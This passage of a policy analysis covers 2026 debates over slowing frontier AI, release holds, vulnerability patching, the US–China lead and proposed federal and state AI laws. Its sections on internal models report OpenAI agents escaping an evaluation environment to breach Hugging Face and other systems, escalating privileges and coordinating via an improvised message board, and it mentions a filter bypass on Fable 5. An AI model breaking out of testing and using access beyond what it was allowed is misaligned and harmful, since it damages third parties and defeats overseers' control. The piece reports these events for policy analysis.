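On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. He argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI progress should slow enough for safety to keep up, according to his later summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

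The commitment was useful, but having evaluators on site does not by itself slow development. The parts of the plan that would change the pace still depended on competitors and governments. Some of Amodei's employees wanted more, and by November they were asking whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, according to a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quoted. Amodei rejected the idea, told staff to stop listening to outside activists and said that the company could pace itself without "shooting itself in the foot".

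On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for legislation, and announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay gave some support to people who had hoped that Anthropic would use its lead to slow down. But he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

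Other critics thought the community had trusted Anthropic too much. In November, the "MisAnthropic Statement" accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its safety pledges. Its unusual mix of signatories included Nate Soares of MIRI and Beff Jezos of e/acc. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also signed, wrote that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. He did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If he is right, Anthropic has less support among safety groups than their public statements suggest.

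### Is it too late for policy?

The argument became more urgent in November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's staff saw internal test scores and information about how the company trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

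Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for that last figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. The overall speed-up still matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the new findings as showing that Anthropic had already reached it.

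Many people in the community now expect dramatic change much sooner. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his baseline scenario for an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI progress, to 2027. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought some people were overreacting. He pointed out that the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months, so the report should not have surprised anyone. He warned against plans that assume the decisive events will come after 2027, and against plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

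Some people concluded that governments could no longer act in time. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that people in the San Francisco Bay Area had "basically given up on legislation" and treaties, which left them trying to persuade companies to pace themselves. She called this "a terrible plan". In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez explains that it might fail because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security around its Astra model. It then released Astra, although outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

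Shakeel Hashim, one of Transformer's writers, argued that giving up on policy was defeatist and premature. He thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law within a few months, but that the odds were "far from zero". The White House could move very quickly, as it had against Anthropic, but he considered it too capricious to rely on. He had more faith in the states, especially California. On 18 November, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting officials order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to design AI, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations, starting in January.

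Timing is a problem for this plan. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, but some of the people Hashim was addressing expected recursive self-improvement by the summer of 2027. The legislature can make a law take effect sooner only with a two-thirds vote. Moses began looking into state politics after reading an estimate that only 15 people worked full-time on AI safety legislation in California, so a few more might make a real difference.

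Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

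None of this would guarantee a slowdown in 2027, but people who gave up on policy were treating the most alarming forecasts as certainties. Christiano's estimate implies about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence will not arrive by November 2027. If it does not, a law that takes effect two months later could still matter.

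## Does holding back a release reduce the danger?

The three communities disagree partly about facts, and events in 2026 provide some evidence. Supporters of holding a model back hope that defenders will fix software before attackers get the same tool. Accelerationists expect competitors to catch up in the meantime, and open-weight advocates doubt that anyone can confine a capability for long.

### How much did defenders repair?

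The best case for giving defenders a head start comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In April, while Anthropic was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that such tools favour defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw and can devote months of expert labour to finding it, while the defender has to find them all. If a model makes every search quick and easy, the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it expects the supply of bugs to run out eventually.

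Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla doesn't usually build a working attack to test whether a bug is exploitable. Even a serious bug is rarely enough on its own to take over Firefox, because an attacker must also get through other layers of protection.

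Mozilla's results also depended on its tools and contributors, not only on the model. An earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to only 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, but Mozilla then built a system that ran many searches in parallel and made the model write a test to prove each bug. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which is more than most software projects could find. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

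Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had a harder time. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 of them. The May figures below come from a chart reproduced by The Decoder, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
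| Flaws that those firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patches that Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |

In May, Anthropic counted only 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic missed those patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

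By November, the 90 days had passed for every report in the May column. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports were surely false alarms or duplicates, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 to maintainers without an outside check. But the numbers best fit Anthropic's third explanation, that finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not track how many have.

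The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. VulnCheck also counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies with early access to Mythos, such as Microsoft and Cisco, can quietly patch their own software without those fixes appearing in the ledger. Outsiders therefore cannot measure what may be the largest benefit of the head start.

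VulnCheck has a better point about wasted work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This is only one project, but it suggests that Anthropic's rate of 94.2% valid findings, which covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, is a poor guide to what reaches a maintainer.

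VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic claimed. But the number could also be low because the head start for defenders worked. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart without knowing what attackers would have done with Mythos.

### How long would a hold have to last?

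Serious bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Under the usual convention, researchers then wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can update. The process therefore takes about two months, even when somebody reports the flaw promptly.

By that standard, the government's delays were too short to help much. Selected partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for 13 days, less than the average time it takes to patch one serious bug. No outside defender has the model during the 30 days in Trump's order. Mozilla's head start came from Anthropic's own decision to stage the release.

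The head start may also have been shorter than it looked. Anthropic didn't release a Mythos-class model to the public until Fable 5 in June, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the result makes it doubtful that Anthropic's delay kept this kind of ability from everyone else until June.

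The Fable directive took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that more than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because it deprived defenders of tools without removing the risk. Krikorian thinks a control can provide time, but that the shortage is of people who can check and patch.

More maintainers would probably help more than a longer hold. Monthly security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, rose from about nine to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive vulnerability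 reports and speed up repairs, which could reduce this duplication. The White House said the programme would use existing resources, so it is unclear whether it will pay for more maintainers.

Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Defenders evidently don't always need exclusive access to a model to benefit from it.

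### The models that stay inside the company

Andrew Curran complained that the GPT-5.6 restrictions slowed the release of models but not their training. In a post quoted by thezvi, he predicted that the gap between public and internal models would "steadily widen".

Holding every new model for the same length of time wouldn't by itself make the public fall further and further behind. If officials hold each model for two months, the public is always two months further behind than it would otherwise be, however many models they review. The gap grows only if the holds get longer or progress speeds up. Faster progress is a realistic possibility, since METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier. At that speed, a two-month hold keeps about as much progress from the public as a four-month hold would have before.

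A wider gap between released and unreleased models would have drawbacks even if nothing went wrong. Outside researchers could not study the most capable models, and legislators would form their opinions of AI from weaker ones.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating its models with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the platform's data-processing system and run their own code there. They then gained higher privileges and moved through Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They also got into other organisations' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

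OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype that was not intended for release", so a check at release would not have covered it.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, days after the government had cleared it for public release. A release review covers a product with its filters in place, so approval gives no assurance about the same model in a laboratory with the filters turned down. The model's involvement therefore doesn't prove that the review was careless.

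OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, the day after it announced the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, when a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the underlying behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The more urgent problem was therefore already inside the company while officials were deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6.

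Release control can still keep a dangerous tool from criminals, even though it does not contain a developer's own agents. But the attack raises a problem for anyone who wants more testing before release. Evaluators often have to reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so they need an environment that the model cannot leave. Trump's order provides for tests of hacking ability, but its published text has no procedure for inspecting the environments where companies run them. Rules on development would address the risk of a model escaping during testing more directly than release control.

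### How much of the American lead would a hold cost?

Curran thought Chinese models were roughly nine months behind and would start closing the gap immediately if every American release became slow and staggered. thezvi accepted that estimate but was less worried, because a two-month hold would still leave a seven-month lead.

Other estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. An earlier edition gave Epoch AI's estimate as three months. The lag looks longer on hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models.

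If a hold delays the American model and leaves the competitor's schedule unchanged, the cost is a simple subtraction:

| Estimate of the lead | Lead with no hold | After a one-month hold | After a two-month hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curran and thezvi, Chinese models | 9 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models on hacking | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 4–5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 2–5 months |
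| Epoch AI, open-weight models in general | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |

A two-month hold would therefore cost less than a quarter of the lead on Curran's estimate but half of it on Epoch's lowest one.

If every model comes out two months late, the lead is permanently two months shorter, but it does not shrink further with each release. For China to keep closing the gap, as Curran predicts, something else would have to happen, such as holds growing ever longer or developers losing enough revenue to slow American research. thezvi also considers the first few weeks of a hold "mostly 'free'", because a developer has other launch preparations to make.

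These estimates of the lead measure different things. Curran gave an impression of Chinese models and no method. Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of Chinese and American models. China makes many of the best open-weight models, but Google and OpenAI have published some too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The lead on an index of general ability may also differ from the lead in hacking, which is what worried officials. And comparing published models reveals little about the models companies haven't released, so it can't measure the lead that would matter most if AI began to speed up AI research.

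The number of months also depends on where one starts counting. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The 3.4 months measure how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, not how long open models will need to reach Fable 5's. Epoch's average gap of eight points is also hard to convert into months. It is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

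The lag also limits the defenders' head start, because keeping a model from criminals achieves much less once they can download an equally capable one. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* quotes an article in which the security expert Bruce Schneier guessed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Fable and that open models were less than a year behind. He concluded that a ban could delay the problem only "for a short while".

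By Epoch's estimate for hacking, that short while would be about six or seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. Mythos may have been unusually far ahead, which would give defenders longer. But by early November, maintainers were known to have released patches for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Holding the model back longer could give maintainers more time only until a competitor released a similar one, and each extra month would shorten the American lead.

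### Do holds slow competitors down too?

Holding back a release may slow the competitor, because some Chinese developers reportedly rely on distillation, which requires access to the model being distilled. The subtraction leaves out this effect.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times in late November, suggests that Chinese developers do depend on American models. According to a person familiar with the matter, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Another source said that the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns.

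The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. Limited access to chips is another cause of delay. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much distillation safeguards contributed.

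Still, the report changes the estimate of how much a hold would shrink the American lead. The lead shrinks by the length of the hold minus the delay it causes the competitor. Suppose an American company holds a model back for two months, and a Chinese competitor loses one month waiting for training data from it. A four-month lead would then shrink to three months instead of two. If the competitor depended on that model completely, the lead would not shrink at all.

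Nobody knows how large that delay would be. The Reuters evidence concerns safeguards on models already on sale, and distillers can change suppliers. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling from Google's and Meta's. Holding back one company's model might therefore slow Moonshot very little, while holding back every leading American model could slow it more. Unlike holding back a release, blocking distillation directly lets honest customers keep using the model.

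## What rules does each side want instead?

Most of the rules proposed since June cover more than the release date, because a hold on release does not affect models a company keeps for internal use.

Some people want very little new law. David Sacks would rely on lawsuits and the companies' own caution, and the open-weights letter asked for public investment and no "premature" restrictions. The more detailed proposals include two bills introduced in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set duties for developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large companies to be able to shut their models down. In November,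 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offered five principles for legislation. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to limit what any president can do to a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei | Center for American Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the rule? | More than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for companies that earn and spend more | Training compute worth over $100 million, and at least $500 million in revenue | Capability thresholds set by an agency | A risk to national security |
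| Who can stop a model? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A qualified agency such as CAISI | The executive branch |
| For how long? | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | No limit | Until the model meets the requirements | Temporarily, with no number given |
| On what standard? | An imminent catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it | An incident that has already happened | Safety and security requirements for each level of capability | Clear requirements that Congress would establish |
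| What appeal? | A hearing, then a court once the order is final | A petition within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court | A defined administrative process | Courts, and possibly Congress |
| Open weights? | Covered, and publishing weights calls for a risk assessment | Downloaded copies exempt for now | Same tests as closed models | Same guardrails as closed models |
| State AI law? | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Not displaced | States may go further in most areas | Not addressed |

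Amodei's position on open weights comes from his July reply to the open-weights letter.

### The two House bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. As introduced in July, before a revision in November, the bill does not make developers wait for approval. It gives them duties that increase with their size:

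- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its risks by the day of launch, and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with the department.
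- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which judges at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate.

The verifier must examine models that a company uses only internally, so it would probably have examined the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh a likely medical advance against a small chance of mass death. But the department would have to set its minimum requirements through public rule-making, so all developers could read them. Not all of them can read the current framework.

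The bill also addresses an early objection from open-source advocates, that a regulator could lower the thresholds to cover more models. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* endorsed the bill on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and presented it as following the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack, and might not cover it. Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. Officials could argue that a test ends once the agents reach someone else's servers. But the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and the model mainly responsible was a prototype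 that OpenAI had not put on sale.

Homeland Security must also update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, and one factor it must consider is how a developer makes its weights available. This should worry open-weight developers, because officials might use an update to try to end the exemption for downloaded models without waiting for Congress.

Other members of Congress want testing before release. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on 21 July that would create a framework for testing models before deployment.

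### Ball and the Center for American Progress

Dean Ball complained in a June Hyperdimensional essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation also posted, that even the administration did not know which safety practices would earn a company its approval.

Ball's earlier work suggests what he would prefer. His draft model law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require transparency from frontier developers, clarify how ordinary liability law applies to them, and create a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This would inform the public and let injured people sue, but disclosure and lawsuits can come too late if a model helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Ball wrote the draft before Mythos, so it does not show what emergency power, if any, he would accept now.

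The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and says another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. It objects to a president doing so alone and in secret. It would require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override "regardless of the authority used", so these rules would cover an export-control directive as well as an order under a new AI law.

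The override would be harder to design than it sounds, because the president could veto it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, not merely by voting among its own members. A restriction that expired unless Congress approved it would be a stronger check, because a president could not keep it going by vetoing a bill.

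### What OpenAI and Amodei ask for

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This went further than Sam Altman's July statement that he was open to mandatory testing. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November proposal more detailed than OpenAI's, with more explicit limits.

Amodei's five principles, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises them, are:

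1. Developers assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models, and the government may block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with the same access as employees, an arrangement he compares to bank supervision.
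4. A significantly more capable model may not help to build its successors for a fixed period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially".
5. An agency sets safety requirements for each level of capability, and blocks models that are too capable for the safeguards around them.

Amodei's proposal is a form of licensing, though under a written standard, and it would give officials much more power than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, officials could stop a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei would also let them stop one because its developer had not met the requirements, even if no catastrophe was imminent.

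The fourth principle goes furthest beyond release control. It would keep each new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days, though customers could use it in the meantime. If a company finished a much better model every four months, that wait would take up half to three-quarters of the time before the next one arrived. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own models in AI research, except for safety work. If so, the wait under the proposed law would be at least four times as long as the company's own.

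Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported criticism from outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Requiring those officials to meet deadlines, give written reasons and allow appeals would partly address this objection. Hot Air complained that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, although this could leave few qualified people to hire.

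In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported the principles but doubted that some of them would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He thought xAI or Meta could easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. He accused Anthropic of already having one safety document written to comply with California's law and another that it actually uses. He also thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving its evaluators full employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. His criticism suggests that a law would need to specify what evaluators may see and what happens if a company refuses.

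Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban instead. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams.

### Compute, capability or revenue?

Each of these rules needs a test for which models or companies it covers. The most common test is the number of operations used in training, and the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set the threshold at 10^26.

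Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues against compute thresholds, while Yo Shavit, who has worked on policy at the same company, defends them as protection for smaller models. A start-up that plans to stay well below the threshold knows the rule will not apply to it and does not have to pay anyone to test its model.

But compute is still a crude proxy for danger, as it was in Biden's order, and distillation makes it cruder, because a developer can use another company's model to reach the same ability with less compute. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it. That reassures open-source developers, but it leaves a gap in the bill, because even the emergency power would not cover a model just below the threshold, however good it was at hacking.

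The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute by its price, so the number of operations needed to reach its threshold rises as prices fall. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the threshold in the other bill. If the rent falls to $1, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26. Each fall in prices would exempt larger models unless Homeland Security changed the definition.

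A capability trigger, which Amodei now favours, is tied directly to the danger. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and a small developer might have to pay for tests just to prove it was exempt. The result would also depend on the test. If officials kept the test secret, as they do under Trump's order, companies could not plan for it.

The other option is to regulate by company size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed rules that cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Large companies can afford to comply, and rules for the whole company can cover what it does before release. But size doesn't reliably indicate risk. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier covers only companies with both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent billions of dollars but sold nothing would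 escape the requirements for a published framework, audits and a verifier. Such a laboratory might be racing to build superintelligence in private, the situation the safety community fears most.

Anthropic's policy framework of June avoided that gap. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it covered developers that used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria every year and moving towards triggers based on what models can do.

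A critic quoted by Hot Air attacked the threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said was in draft legislation that Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating. He estimated that today's frontier models use about 10^27 operations, so the threshold would be only 1% of that. His objection is strong if the threshold is the only test, but much weaker if the draft also keeps the June framework's tests for revenue or spending, since few small companies would meet either.

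The best available rule probably combines these measures. With a threshold based on compute or spending, companies can know in advance whether they must test a model, and the safeguards it needs can depend on the results. Congress would have to let officials lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, perhaps lowering it only after a public finding that smaller models had become dangerous. Small developers would lose some certainty, but they would get notice and a chance to object.

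### The Fable 5 case under the two bills

On 12 June the Commerce Department acted on Amazon's report of a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the department's stated reason as "undefined national security concerns". Events would have gone differently if either House bill had been fully in force and officials had issued an order under it then.

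| | What happened | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What the official must find | A national-security concern | An imminent catastrophic risk | That a covered incident has occurred |
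| When Congress hears | No deadline | By 15 June | After the order, with no deadline |
| First appeal decided | No formal appeal | By 12 July, if Anthropic applies on 12 June | By 19 June, if Anthropic petitions on 14 June |
| Ordinary court review | Very limited under export law | Only after a final order | Available until 11 August |
| When the order ends | 30 June | By 27 July, unless a final order replaces it | No fixed date |

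Under the FRONTIER Act, Howard Lutnick would still have made the decision. Anthropic's verifier might have brought the problem to him, since it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding one. Before acting, he would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the fault, or explain in writing why the danger left no time for that. There would then be a record of whether officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault, which Sacks and Anthropic disagree about.

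Lutnick would also have needed much stronger evidence than officials are known to have had. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Amazon technique exposed some software flaws and produced one working demonstration of an attack. Unless officials had unpublished evidence, that falls well short of the bill's definition.

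Anthropic's best-known defence was to show that other models could find the same flaws, but this might not have helped as much as it hoped. The bill excludes information that is already public only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so the same answer from a Chinese chatbot would not count. Anthropic would have done better to show that somebody had already published the flaws. It could also have relied on another part of the definition, which covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". A hearing officer would then have had to decide whether help from a public chatbot was publicly available.

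The bill would not necessarily have brought Fable 5 back sooner. An initial order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the actual controls, and no court can review it in that time except on constitutional grounds. The government does not have to publish initial orders, only final ones. Anthropic could have asked Lutnick to withdraw the order, and he would have had 14 days to answer. Once Anthropic met the order's conditions, he would have had to lift it. That would have made it harder for the government to ask for unrelated concessions, such as the computing power Anthropic promised for official testing.

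The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have given officials no power over Fable 5, because nobody had died or lost $100 million, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or escaped its developer's control. The bill is designed for models that misbehave on their own, but the dispute over Fable was about what people might use it to do.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not limit other powers, so Commerce could still have sent its export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason.

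This clause has a loophole because whether it applies depends on the reason officials give for acting. If they cited an imminent disaster, they would have to follow the bill's procedure. If they cited a vague concern about foreign access, as Commerce did in June, they could argue that export law still applied. Officials would therefore have an incentive to give less specific reasons. The Center for American Progress demands the same safeguards under any legal authority, which would close the loophole. Congress could adopt this proposal by extending the clause to every national-security restriction on a model's release.

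### Should states be able to go further?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' safety reports and help enforce the federal rules.

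The word "new" could mean duties created after the federal act, which would spare laws that states have already passed, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, which might not spare them.

California's November recommendations might survive the bill better than a state licensing scheme would. The bill expressly displaces any state rule that requires certification before a model is released, if the rule is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. The governor's panel proposed emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI-designed AI, which are not obviously matters of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, and the bill's clause on exclusive emergency powers restricts only federal officials. Developers could still argue in court that a state shutdown order interfered with the federal system.

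California therefore has a reason to write a narrow emergency law instead of a general approval system. thezvi called the panel's report "excellent".

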